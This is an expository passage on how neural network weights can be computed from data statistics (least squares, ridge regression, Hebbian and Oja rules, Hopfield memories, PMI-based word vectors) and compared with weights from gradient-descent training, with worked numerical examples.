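# When weights computed from data statistics rival trained neural networks

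## Computed weights and trained weights

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It contains adjustable numbers called weights, from a few dozen in a textbook example to many billions in a large language model. The usual way to set them is gradient descent, which starts from random values and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the network's error on a set of examples.

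Weights can also be computed without training, by counting things in the data, solving an equation, or copying pieces of the data into the network. The resulting networks often perform worse than trained ones, but sometimes they do about as well, and in a few cases their weights are close to the ones that gradient descent reaches. These methods are interesting partly because an equation may take less time to solve than a network takes to train, but mainly because a person can read a count or an equation. If a table of word counts yields the same word vectors as a training run, the training may have been an indirect way of counting, though the match alone may not be enough to show this.

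### Layers, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is made of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the total. In *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*, Alasmary (2026) works through a network with three inputs, two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of five and four nodes, and three outputs. This network has 47 weights and 12 biases. The outputs of the hidden layers are called features. The last layer, called the readout, computes the network's output from weighted sums of features.

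The loss is a single number for how wrong the outputs are. Alasmary uses half the squared difference between output and target, where the half only cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating the square. Each weight has a slope, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight grows, and all the slopes together form the gradient. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number, called the step size or learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. It then recalculates the slopes and repeats. Large networks use stochastic gradient descent, which takes less computation because it estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples each time.

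For some models, one can directly compute the weights that minimize the loss. If the output is a weighted sum, the squared loss is shaped like a bowl, and setting every slope to zero gives a set of linear equations. In a deeper network, the weights sit inside nested nonlinear functions. According to Alasmary, the direct method then fails because no algebraic formula solves the resulting equations and the loss has many low points instead of one. Constructions that do without training mostly avoid this problem by fixing the difficult layers some other way, so that only a bowl-shaped problem remains, or by replacing the loss with a similar one that has an exact solution.

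Trained weights have been adjusted repeatedly to lower a loss, usually by gradient descent. Computed weights come from counting, solving an equation, sampling from the data or applying a fixed formula, without gradient descent on the network's loss. They are usually computed from data statistics, which are quantities calculated from the dataset alone, such as a mean, a count of how often one word follows another, or a covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

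### One slope, two routes

Take three examples with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and targets 1, 2 and 2, and a model with one weight w that predicts w times the input. No value of w gets all three right. Half the summed squared error is

½[(w − 1)² + (2w − 2)² + (3w − 2)²],

and its slope is 14w − 11. The 14 is the sum of the squared inputs (1 + 4 + 9) and the 11 is the sum of each input times its target (1 + 4 + 6). Set the slope to zero and the answer is w = 11/14, about 0.786. That is the least-squares solution, and it is a computed weight in closed form, which means that an explicit formula or a standard matrix operation gives it directly.

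Now train the same weight. Start at w = 0 with a step size of 0.05. The slope there is −11, so the first step moves w to 0.05 × 11 = 0.55. The slope at 0.55 is −3.3, which moves w to 0.715, and the next step reaches 0.7645. Each step removes 70% of the remaining distance, so the sequence converges to 11/14 as well. (A step size above 1/7 would overshoot by more each time and never settle.)

Both routes depend on the data only through the sums 14 and 11, so any other dataset with the same two sums would give the same final slope and the same steps toward it.

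### Ridge regression, eigenvectors and singular values

With many inputs and outputs, the method is the same, but the numbers become tables. Let X hold one example per row and Y the matching targets. XᵀX replaces 14, XᵀY replaces 11, and the least-squares weights are W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. This formula fails when X has more columns than examples, or when one column duplicates another, because XᵀX then has no inverse and infinitely many choices of W fit equally well.

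Ridge regression is the standard repair. It adds a penalty to the loss, a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights (halved here, like the error), and the solution becomes

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse now exists for any positive λ, and the weights shrink toward zero. In the example above the ridge slope is 11/(14 + λ). A λ of 1 gives 0.733. A λ of 6 gives 0.55, which is exactly where gradient descent stood after one step. That is no great coincidence, since stopping early and penalising large weights both hold a model near its starting point of zero.

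When a network's features replace X, the same formula gives a solved readout, which is a readout found by least squares or ridge regression while all the earlier layers stay fixed. *Parameter-Free Hypergraph Neural Network for Few-Shot Node Classification* (2025) describes an example. Its network is linear, so the weight matrix that minimises squared error on the labelled examples has an exact formula. The method approximates this formula to avoid a computationally intensive matrix inversion.

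Other constructions rest on eigenvectors. Most vectors change direction when a matrix multiplies them. An eigenvector only stretches or shrinks (or flips), and the factor is its eigenvalue. Suppose a two-word vocabulary has the table of association scores

[2 1]
[1 2].

Multiplying the table by the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying it by (1, −1) leaves that vector unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. A symmetric table like this one is a sum of simple tables, one for each eigenvector, and the eigenvalue measures how much each contributes. Keeping only the (1, 1) part gives a table with 1.5 in every cell, which preserves the association between the words but loses the difference between them.

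The singular value decomposition does the same job for any table, including a rectangular one such as words by documents. It breaks the table into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. The stretch factors are called singular values, and keeping only the d largest gives the closest rank-d table to the original, measured by summed squared difference. In practice, this compresses each word's row of fifty thousand counts into a few hundred numbers.

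### How much of the network the data determines

Methods for building networks without training vary considerably in how much of the network they compute from the data. At one extreme, the hidden layers have fixed random weights, and the method uses the data only to solve for the readout.

The data can also supply the hidden layers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) cut small squares at random from the training photographs, whitened them (a linear transformation that evens out the variation and removes the correlation between pixels) and used them as the filters of a hidden layer. They call a representation data-driven if it depends on the training set in this way and data-independent if it does not.

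At the far end, the data determines every weight once a person has chosen a few settings. Word vectors are the clearest example. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) showed in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* that a close relative of the word2vec algorithm converges to the leading eigenvectors of a normalised co-occurrence table, M\*, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses this result to construct its word vectors from those eigenvectors.

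All of these constructions depend on their designers' choices, such as the size of the image squares and the number of eigenvectors. Even "data-independent" filters may still have a shape that people settled on because it works in trained networks. Evaluating each construction therefore involves asking what its designer already knew about training, as well as what the data contributed.

### Three awkward cases

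The definition of computed weights is unclear in some cases, such as when the calculation is iterative. To find the leading eigenvector of the two-word table, a computer can start from (1, 0) and multiply repeatedly to get (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13), which approach the direction (1, 1). This resembles training, but matrices larger than four by four have no general algebraic formula for their eigenvalues, so every practical method iterates. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) notes that the expression in the word-vector result is exact, but that using it generally means diagonalising M\* numerically. It seems reasonable to count these weights as computed, because the table alone determines the answer (up to its sign) and iterating only makes it more precise.

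Gradient descent on the slope also converges to a number that the data determine in advance. For any bowl-shaped problem, computed and trained weights differ in little besides procedure. The distinction matters more in a deep network, where the final weights depend on the random start, the order of the batches and when training stops.

The distinction between computed and trained weights also blurs when a formula comes from analysing gradient descent. In the slope example, after k steps of size 0.05 from zero, w equals (11/14)(1 − 0.3ᵏ), so setting k = 3 gives 0.7645 without running any steps. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives similar formulas for attention-based transformers, the family of networks behind current language models. Early in training, the output matrix is close to the number of steps times the learning rate times a table of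 how often each word-piece follows another. The corresponding approximation for the slope is 11 times the number of steps times the step size. With a step size of 0.05, it is exact after the first step, but after the second it gives 1.1, where the true value is 0.715. With a step size of 0.001, it is more accurate, giving 0.110 after ten steps, where the true value is 0.103. In the paper's bounds, the error also grows as the steps accumulate.

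Weights from such a formula are computed, since nobody runs gradient descent to get them. But the formula needs more than data statistics, because it also uses the step count and learning rate of a training run, and someone had to study training to derive it. Karkada and colleagues' formula for the final vectors has no step count, but they also derived it by studying training. They replaced the word2vec loss with an approximation and worked out where gradient descent with infinitely small steps would lead. Results like these are good evidence about training, but weaker evidence that anyone could have found the weights without it.

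Some networks combine computed and trained weights. Thiry and colleagues took their filters from the data but trained the linear classifier on top by stochastic gradient descent, for 175 passes through the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. Only the hidden layer is computed, so it is more accurate to label the layers separately. Such a network tests whether the hidden layer needs training, which for many purposes is the more interesting question.

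### Match in score, in function and in weights

Saying that a model with computed weights "performs as well as a trained network" can mean at least three things. A match in score means the two models do equally well on a test. A match in function means they give nearly the same output on each input, including the inputs they get wrong. A match in weights means the computed weights or internal representations nearly equal the trained ones.

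Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gets questions 1 and 2 wrong, and the other gets 9 and 10 wrong. Both score 80%, but they disagree on four of the ten questions. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives the general limits. The rate of disagreement is at least the difference between the two error rates and at most their sum, or 100% if the sum is larger. Two models that each score 80% can therefore disagree on 0 to 40% of the questions, and the pair in this example disagrees at the maximum rate.

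Trained networks with similar accuracy often disagree with one another on individual predictions. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of several networks on medical images, varying only the random starting values of the last layer. In nearly every case, a statistical test found no significant difference between the copies' accuracies. Yet the share of images on which at least some copies disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Engineers call this problem churn when it arises from replacing one model with another. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) discusses churn and ways to reduce it.

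It is unfair to expect a computed model to agree with a trained one more closely than two trained models agree with each other. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that two independent training runs of a well-calibrated network disagree about as often as each one makes errors. A computed model that disagrees with a trained one no more often than this matches its function about as well as a second trained model would.

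High agreement can also mislead. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers to classify elliptic curves (a type of cubic equation) by rank, a whole number that reflects how plentiful an equation's rational solutions are. Pairs of networks agreed on 99.2% of test curves, which Konda calls near-identical. But each network errs on only about 0.9% of curves, so no pair could have disagreed on much more than 1.8%, and the observed 0.8% is roughly what the rule of thumb predicts. By these figures, two networks share a little over half of their mistakes. Agreement also depends on the inputs tested. For example, the functions x and x² are equal at 0 and 1 but differ at 2.

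Networks with different weights can compute the same function. A chain of two nodes that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 always has the same output as one that multiplies by 1 and then by 6. Larger networks have many more equivalent sets of weights, because swapping two nodes in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the output. *Model Merging* (2026) counts these arrangements by multiplying the factorials of the layer widths. For Alasmary's small network, with layers of five and four nodes, that gives 120 × 24 = 2,880 arrangements of the same function. Along the straight line between the raw weights of two of Konda's transformers, accuracy at the worst point fell to 44% on average, on a task where guessing gets about half right. Konda did not line up the corresponding nodes first, so this shows that the raw weights differ but leaves open whether the networks differ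 in more than the arrangement of their nodes.

A fair test of whether two sets of weights match therefore has to allow for harmless rearrangements. Karkada and colleagues' word vectors can all be rotated together without changing any inner product between them, so the formula determines the vectors only up to a rotation. But a test can also allow too much. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if any invertible linear transformation counts as harmless, practically all representations are equivalent when there are more nodes than test inputs.

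Computed weights that closely match the trained weights in one part of a network may not match the whole network's score either. In the transformer that Konda examined closely, the input weights of the most informative node follow the Mestre–Nagao sum, a formula from number theory, with a correlation of 0.95. Given two random curves, one of each rank, that sum alone puts them in the right order about 95% of the time, while the whole network does so more than 99.9% of the time.

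### What a fair comparison holds equal

Most published comparisons use scores, which depend on much besides where the weights came from. The two models should have the same training data. A method that computes its statistics from a large unlabelled collection has had extra data, even if its labelled examples are the same. The easiest difference to overlook is augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training examples. Thiry and colleagues, for example, used random mirror images and shifted crops. If only one model gets these copies, the comparison is partly one of dataset size.

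Architecture also matters, especially width. Thiry and colleagues report 85.6% on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 image patches, and list the same figure for an earlier method by Recht and colleagues that used 200,000. The methods also differ in how they encode an image and in the classifier on top, so the equal scores are very weak evidence about the patches themselves. If a computed network needs twenty times the width of a trained one to reach the same score, it has still matched that score, but a reader would want to know about the difference in width.

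Wider models need more compute, and closed-form solutions need more resources than they appear to. Solving for a readout on 100,000 features requires a 100,000 by 100,000 matrix, which takes up about 80 gigabytes in double precision, even before it is inverted. Comparisons should report the compute and memory used by both methods, including any search for good settings.

That search is tuning, and it can favour either side. Ridge regression has one main setting, λ, while a trained network has the learning rate, the schedule, the batch size and more, so a carelessly tuned network is easy to beat. Among Lockfisch and colleagues' copies of one network on breast ultrasound, accuracy varied by as much as 16% from the random start alone, and the copy whose settings they had tuned was no better than the rest. Several training runs with different seeds are therefore a better baseline than one. The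 test also needs to be large enough to separate the models. With 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 80% will often score 76% or 84% by chance, so a "match" may mean only that the test was too small.

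## Weights set by Hebbian rules

One of the oldest ways to compute weights comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that when one brain cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. In artificial networks this became Hebb's rule, which changes each weight by a small constant times the product of the activities of the two nodes it joins. The rule is local because it uses only those two activities and no information about errors at the network's output.

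Suppose a layer has to store pairs of vectors, each made of a key k (the input) and a value v (the output to recall). Set the two ends of the layer to one pair and apply Hebb's rule with a constant of 1. The weight from input j to output i grows by entry i of the value times entry j of the key, and the full table of these products is the outer product vkᵀ. After n pairs, the weight matrix is

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ.

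This sum is a data statistic that doesn't depend on the order of the pairs. Recalling v₁ takes one multiplication, Wk₁, which equals v₁ times the inner product k₁·k₁, plus v₂ times k₂·k₁, and so on for the remaining pairs. If the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles, every term but the first is zero and the layer returns v₁ exactly.

### The Hopfield network

John Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns of +1s and −1s, and each pattern serves as both key and value. The weight between two units is the product of their values, summed over the stored patterns and divided by the number of units, N. No unit connects to itself. Recall starts from a damaged pattern and updates one unit at a time, setting it to the sign of the weighted sum of the other units' states.

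Suppose a network of eight units stores two patterns, one all +1 and the other four +1 followed by four −1. Two units in the same half agree in both patterns, so the weight between them is (1 + 1)/8 = 1/4. Two units in different halves agree in one pattern and disagree in the other, so their weight is 0. If the network starts from the all-+1 pattern with the first unit flipped to −1, that unit's weighted inputs total 3/4, from the three intact units in its half, so it flips back to +1. If the second unit updates first, its total is (−1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1/4 and it stays at +1. The network recovers the pattern whatever order the units update in.

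If two units in the same half are flipped, the outcome depends on the update order. If an intact unit in that half updates first, its total is −1/4, so it flips too, and the half ends up all −1. The result, four −1 followed by four +1, is a stable state that was not one of the stored patterns. It is the negative of the second pattern, and Hebb's rule gives both the same weights because the products of their entries are the same.

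*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) gives the proof that the network always settles. The energy is minus the sum, over all pairs of units, of the weight times the two states. When a unit flips to match the sign of its total weighted input, the energy falls by twice the size of that total. Since the number of states is finite, the flipping has to stop. In the example, one flip lowers the energy from −1.5 to −3. The proof requires symmetric weights and one update at a time, and it guarantees only that the network stops, possibly at the wrong memory.

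With many random patterns, each unit's total contains a signal of size 1 from the correct pattern and noise from the others. For p patterns and N units, the variance of the noise is about p/N. At p/N = 0.138, a normal curve with that variance puts only about 0.4% of units on the wrong side of zero. But each wrong unit adds to the noise on the others, and above roughly this ratio the state near the stored pattern is no longer stable. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, credit the approximate figure of 0.14 to Hopfield's 1982 paper, while Dehghani credits the exact limit to later work by Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky.

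The limit applies to independent random patterns in a very large network. It would allow only one pattern in eight units, but the example holds two because they are at right angles. The limit comes more from Hebb's rule than from the network. According to Dehghani, other rules for setting the same weights can store close to N patterns by some criteria, so 1,000 units could hold close to 1,000 patterns instead of about 138.

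### What error correction adds

The trouble with Hebb's rule is easiest to see with two keys that overlap. Let the key (1, 0) have the value 1 and the key (0.8, 0.6) the value −1. Both keys have length 1, and their inner product is 0.8. The Hebbian weights are

1 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.2, −0.6).

The first key then returns 0.2 and the second returns 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.2, because each key returns its own value plus 0.8 of the other's, and the two nearly cancel. The weights (1, −3) return both values exactly, giving 1 for the first key and 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 for the second.

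Least squares computes the weights as W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, where X holds the inputs and Y the targets. The factor XᵀY is the Hebbian sum, which records how inputs correlate with targets. The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹, which Hebb's rule leaves out, corrects for correlations among the inputs. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) explains that the Hebbian sum gives error-free recall when the inputs, or keys, are at right angles to each other and have length 1, and that Teuvo Kohonen's classic work used least squares for other keys.

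Gradient descent makes the same correction gradually. With zero initial weights, a step size of 1 and half the summed squared error as the loss, the outputs start at zero, so the errors equal the targets and the first step gives the Hebbian weights (0.2, −0.6). The remaining errors are 0.8 and −0.8. The second step adds each key times its remaining error, giving (0.36, −1.08), and every later step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to (1, −3). Hebb's rule is therefore equivalent to one step of gradient descent from zero weights, before the overlap between keys affects the updates.

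If only the sign of the output counted, the Hebbian weights would score as well as the other solution. With more pairs, the interference starts to cause wrong answers. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculated how many pairs this takes. They stored n pairs of random d-dimensional vectors in a d × d matrix and counted a recall as correct if the right value scored higher than the other n − 1. They proved that the best possible matrix recalls every pair once d² exceeds 2n log n, while the Hebbian sum needs d² to exceed 8n log n, or four times as many weights.

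The factor of four comes from noise in the scores. In the Hebbian memory, right answers score about 1 and wrong ones about 0, with the same noise on both. A typical key succeeds if the highest wrong score stays below 1. For all n keys to succeed, the noise has to be half as large, because the lowest right score falls about as far below 1 as the highest wrong score rises above 0. Halving the noise takes four times as many weights.

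Barnfield and colleagues also found a way to repair a Hebbian memory without gradient descent. They build the memory on most of the coordinates and find the few keys whose margins are too small. They then use the remaining coordinates to add outer products for those keys alone, each scaled in proportion to the key's shortfall. The repaired memory reaches the optimal threshold.

### Oja's rule and principal components

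Hebb's rule also has a problem with stability. A node with output y = w·x changes its weights by ηyx, where η is the step size. Larger weights give larger outputs, which give larger changes, so the weights grow without limit. In 1982 Erkki Oja proposed rescaling the weight vector to length 1 after each update. For a small η the length after an update is about 1 + ηy², and dividing by it while dropping terms in η² gives

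Δw = η(yx − y²w).

*The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) works through the expansion in full. The rule is still local because the new term uses only the node's output and the weight itself.

Averaging the rule over the data shows where the weights end up. If the inputs have mean zero, the average of xxᵀ is their covariance matrix C, and the average change is η[Cw − (wᵀCw)w]. This is zero only when Cw is a multiple of w, so w has to be an eigenvector of C. The squared length of w changes at a rate proportional to (wᵀCw)(1 − |w|²), so it moves toward 1.

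Every eigenvector of length 1 meets this condition, but w converges to the leading one, which is the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. The part of w along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ grows at the rate λᵢ − wᵀCw. The subtracted term is the same for all the parts, so the ratio of part i to the leading part changes at the rate λᵢ − λ₁. This rate is negative, so every other part fades relative to the leading one.

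Suppose C is the earlier two-word table, with eigenvalues 3 and 1. The starting weights (1, 0) contain equal parts of (1, 1) and (1, −1). With a step size of 0.01, the unwanted part falls to about 14% of the other after 100 steps and 0.25% after 300, and the weights approach (0.71, 0.71). (The starting weights must contain at least a little of the leading eigenvector, and with single examples in place of the average, the step size has to shrink over time or the weights keep jittering.)

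Oja's rule, a local learning rule, produces weights that match, up to sign, an eigenvector that can be computed directly from the covariance matrix. *Speeding up PCA with priming* (2021) describes an extension, Sanger's rule, in which each node finds the next component by subtracting from its input what it and the earlier nodes have reconstructed. Such weights count as computed for the same reason as eigenvectors found by repeated multiplication, although *Normative framework for deriving neural networks with multi-compartmental neurons and non-Hebbian plasticity* (2023) notes that Oja's rule is also stochastic gradient descent on the error in reconstructing the input.

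### Deep Hebbian networks

Principal components are rarely enough to classify images, and stacking linear layers doesn't help. Deep Hebbian networks therefore add nonlinear activations and competition, so that different nodes respond to different features. Their weights are also a borderline case between computed and trained, because the rules adjust them repeatedly but usually without labels or an error signal from the output.

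Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, used a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 nodes. For each image, their rule moves the weights of the most strongly driven node toward the image and those of a lower-ranked node away from it. The underlying rule reduces to Oja's when the learning function is linear and p, which sets how the rule measures the length of a weight vector, equals 2. They then froze the hidden layer and trained the readout on labels by gradient descent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the test error was 1.52%, against about 1.5% for a network of the same size that they trained end to end. On CIFAR-10, the error was 49.25%, against 44.74% for the network trained end to end.

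The Hebbian and trained networks had matching scores on MNIST but clearly different weights. The trained network had large weights on pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost always blank, while the Hebbian network had weights of zero there. On CIFAR-10, the comparison wasn't quite equal, because Krotov and Hopfield gave the Hebbian network a much steeper activation function than the trained one.

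*Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) used a method called SoftHebb to train a deeper network. Its hidden layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. A softmax, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1, divides each update among the nodes, and every node except the strongest learns with the sign reversed. Each layer is trained in one pass through the images and is then frozen before the next one starts. The researchers trained the readout, a linear classifier, on labels with a cross-entropy loss (a standard loss for classification), for 50 passes on CIFAR-10.

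With three hidden layers, SoftHebb reached 80.3% on CIFAR-10. The same network scored 84.0% with backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the gradient by passing errors back through the layers. With a single layer, random filters scored 63.9%, which indicates how much of the accuracy came from the architecture. SoftHebb scored 71.1% and backpropagation 72.4%. An older Hebbian rule, which updates only the winning neuron, scored 62.7%, less than the random filters. Without convolution, SoftHebb scored 43.9% with one hidden layer and 32.9% with two. Convolution, pooling and batch normalisation were already standard in trained networks, and Journé and colleagues chose the rest of the design through a search guided by the literature and intuition.

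On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes, SoftHebb reached 27.3% and random weights in the same architecture 14.0%. Journé and colleagues could not afford to run backpropagation there. Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*, supply the comparison, using SoftHebb's architectures throughout:

| What sets the hidden weights | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
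|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb, from images alone | 80.36% | 26.08% |
| Sign of the backpropagated gradient, fixed step | 81.01% | not reported |
| Hua and colleagues: Hebbian step size, backpropagated sign | 86.41% | 53.71% |
| Backpropagation | 86.98% | 58.84% |

SoftHebb trails backpropagation by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 33 on ImageNet. Journé and colleagues had found a CIFAR-10 gap of under 4 points, so the choice of baseline accounts for some of the 7-point gap. Hebbian filters learn features that are common in the images, whether or not they help separate the classes, and this seems to matter much more with 1,000 classes than with ten.

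Hua and colleagues come much closer to backpropagation. With ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, they reach 73.14% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.99% for backpropagation. But their method is only partly Hebbian. A local rule sets the size of each weight change, while the backpropagated gradient sets its sign, so every update needs the full backward pass that Hebbian learning is supposed to avoid. The local rule does help. In a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, using the signs alone gave 63.22% accuracy, and combining them with the local rule gave 86.72%. Still, these are trained weights, and the result is poor evidence that correlation can replace error correction.

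Methods that train hidden layers without backpropagation have improved slowly since SoftHebb. *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (2025) reports 81.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without using labels in the hidden layers. Its advantage over SoftHebb is larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where it reaches 40.33% against SoftHebb's 34.12% in the same network. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) uses labels and reaches 80.69% on CIFAR-10 with a class score that sums activity across layers, so using labels doesn't by itself seem to close the gap with backpropagation. On the full ImageNet, *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026), which gives each layer its own loss, reports 25.70%, about 2 points below SoftHebb by the paper's own comparison.

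A local rule can match backpropagation if hidden layers also receive input from the layers above. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) uses a Hebbian update in small networks whose top-down connections mirror the bottom-up ones. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set with pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, its results differed from those of backpropagation in the same architecture by less than the usual variation between random seeds. The lack of feedback probably limits SoftHebb more than the locality of its rule does.

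### Transformer layers as associative memories

The outer-product memory has found a second use as a description of transformers. In an attention layer, trained matrices turn each word-piece into a key, a value and a query. The layer compares the current query q with the earlier keys and returns a weighted mixture of their values. If the weights of the mixture were just the inner products kᵢ·q, the output would be

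v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q,

which is exactly recall from a Hebbian memory that the layer writes afresh for each text.

Standard attention reduces interference by passing the inner products through a softmax first. In the example with two overlapping keys, suppose the first key is the query and the inner products are multiplied by 10 before the softmax. Attention then gives 88% of the weight to the first value and 12% to the second, and returns 0.76, compared with 0.2 for the Hebbian sum. *Universal Hopfield Networks* (2022) shows that this operation is equivalent to one update of a modern Hopfield network that stores keys with separate values. The equivalence is exact, but it covers only what happens after the layer has produced its keys and values, which it does with trained matrices.

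*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats attention as short-term memory and the permanent weights of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, as long-term memory. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) had already described weight matrices in general as associative memories. When the embeddings (the vectors that stand for word-pieces) are nearly orthogonal, a matrix can store associations as a weighted sum of outer products, and gradient descent leads to weights of this form.

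Being able to write a weight matrix as a sum of outer products is weak evidence on its own. For any linear layer, the gradient from one example is the outer product of an error signal and the input, so training always adds up outer products. Any matrix can also be written as such a sum using the singular value decomposition. The sum is informative only if its vectors stand for recognisable things, such as a subject and a fact about it, and the strength of each term follows a simple rule.

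The clearest support comes from simplified models. *Birth of a Transformer* fixes the embeddings at random values, and *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that shallow transformers can store facts at close to the best possible rate by combining associative memories. For large language models, *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) treats the feed-forward layers and two of the attention matrices as associative memories, partly because earlier researchers had edited individual facts in feed-forward layers on that assumption. That paper's simple formula requires orthogonal embeddings, however, and a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors can have at most 4,096 of them, far fewer than the word-pieces in a typical vocabulary. *Birth of a Transformer* also notes that inputs inside a transformer are often sums of several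 embeddings. A linear memory handles each embedding in the sum separately, so any association that depends on their combination needs a nonlinear layer.

Even when a trained layer is designed as a linear memory, its weights aren't Hebbian. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) compares single matrices trained on random pairs with the outer-product sum. The trained matrices stored substantially more pairs, in line with the fourfold gap that theory predicts. In the Hebbian memory, the scores of the right answers vary widely, so some are needlessly high and others too low. The theory predicts that, below capacity, the best weights put the score of nearly every right answer just above the highest wrong score, and the trained matrices behaved similarly. The paper also cites an earlier result that a single step of gradient descent on a loss that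 rewards only correlation produces the Hebbian matrix. The outer-product sum may therefore describe a transformer best near the start of training, which is also when the word-piece counts of Im and colleagues approximate its output matrix.

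## Word vectors computed from co-occurrence counts

A Hebbian memory adds up which inputs and outputs occurred together. Similarly, counting which words occur near each other in text can produce word vectors, also called embeddings, and in this case the computed weights come close to the trained ones. Words with similar meanings should have similar vectors, and counting can achieve this because such words tend to appear near similar sets of words.

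*Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (Kenyon-Dean, 2019) describes an early method from 1996, in which a word's vector was its row of co-occurrence counts. Out of 70,000 words, the nearest neighbours of "cardboard" were "plastic", "rubber" and "glass". But the vectors could have 140,000 entries, too many for most other programs to use as input. Researchers shortened them with the singular value decomposition, which took a lot of memory, or trained neural networks to find short vectors directly, which could take months. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, made the training fast, and its vectors became standard in language software.

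### Real pairs and random pairs

Word2vec trains its word vectors to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring words from random ones. It pairs each word in the text with the words a few places to either side. For each real pair, it also makes k false ones, called negative samples, by keeping the first word and drawing the second at random, with common words more likely to be drawn.

The network has two tables of vectors, one for the first word in a pair and one for the second. The pair's score x is the inner product of its two vectors, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the score into a probability that the pair is real. The loss is −log σ(x) for a real pair and −log σ(−x) for a false one. Gradient descent therefore pulls together the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushes apart those of random pairs. After training, users generally keep the first table and discard the second.

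Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which scores would minimise this loss. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of real pairs that consist of words i and j, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the shares of the individual words. For each real pair in the text, the combination of i and j turns up on average Pᵢⱼ times as a real pair and kPᵢPⱼ times as a false one. Its contribution to the loss is

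Pᵢⱼ log(1 + e⁻ˣ) + kPᵢPⱼ log(1 + eˣ),

and the slope of this is kPᵢPⱼσ(x) − Pᵢⱼσ(−x). At the minimum the slope is zero, and because σ(x)/σ(−x) equals eˣ, the best score is

x = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ) − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks introduced to language research in 1990. It is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words co-occur and how often they would if they were independent. The number of negative samples only shifts every score by the same constant.

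Suppose two words have probabilities 0.02 and 0.03. If they were independent, they would co-occur with probability 0.0006. If they instead co-occur with probability 0.002, the ratio is 3.33 and the PMI is about 1.20. With one negative sample per real pair, σ(1.20) is 0.77. This is the correct answer to the guessing task, since the fraction of this combination's appearances that are real pairs is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0006), or 0.77.

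The derivation lets each score take its best value independently of the others, which is possible only if the vectors have enough dimensions. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out that the proof assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words or contexts. In practice, a vocabulary of 10,000 words might have 200-dimensional vectors. One table of these vectors contains 2 million numbers, while a symmetric table of scores for the same words has about 50 million distinct entries. So the trained vectors can only approximate the PMI table, and the formula doesn't determine which approximation gradient descent will find.

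Part of the answer is that an error on a frequent pair increases the loss more than an error on a rare one. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) accordingly writes word2vec as a weighted least-squares fit to the shifted PMI table. The singular value decomposition would solve this kind of problem exactly if the weights were equal, but with arbitrary weights the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

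### Positive PMI and the first comparisons

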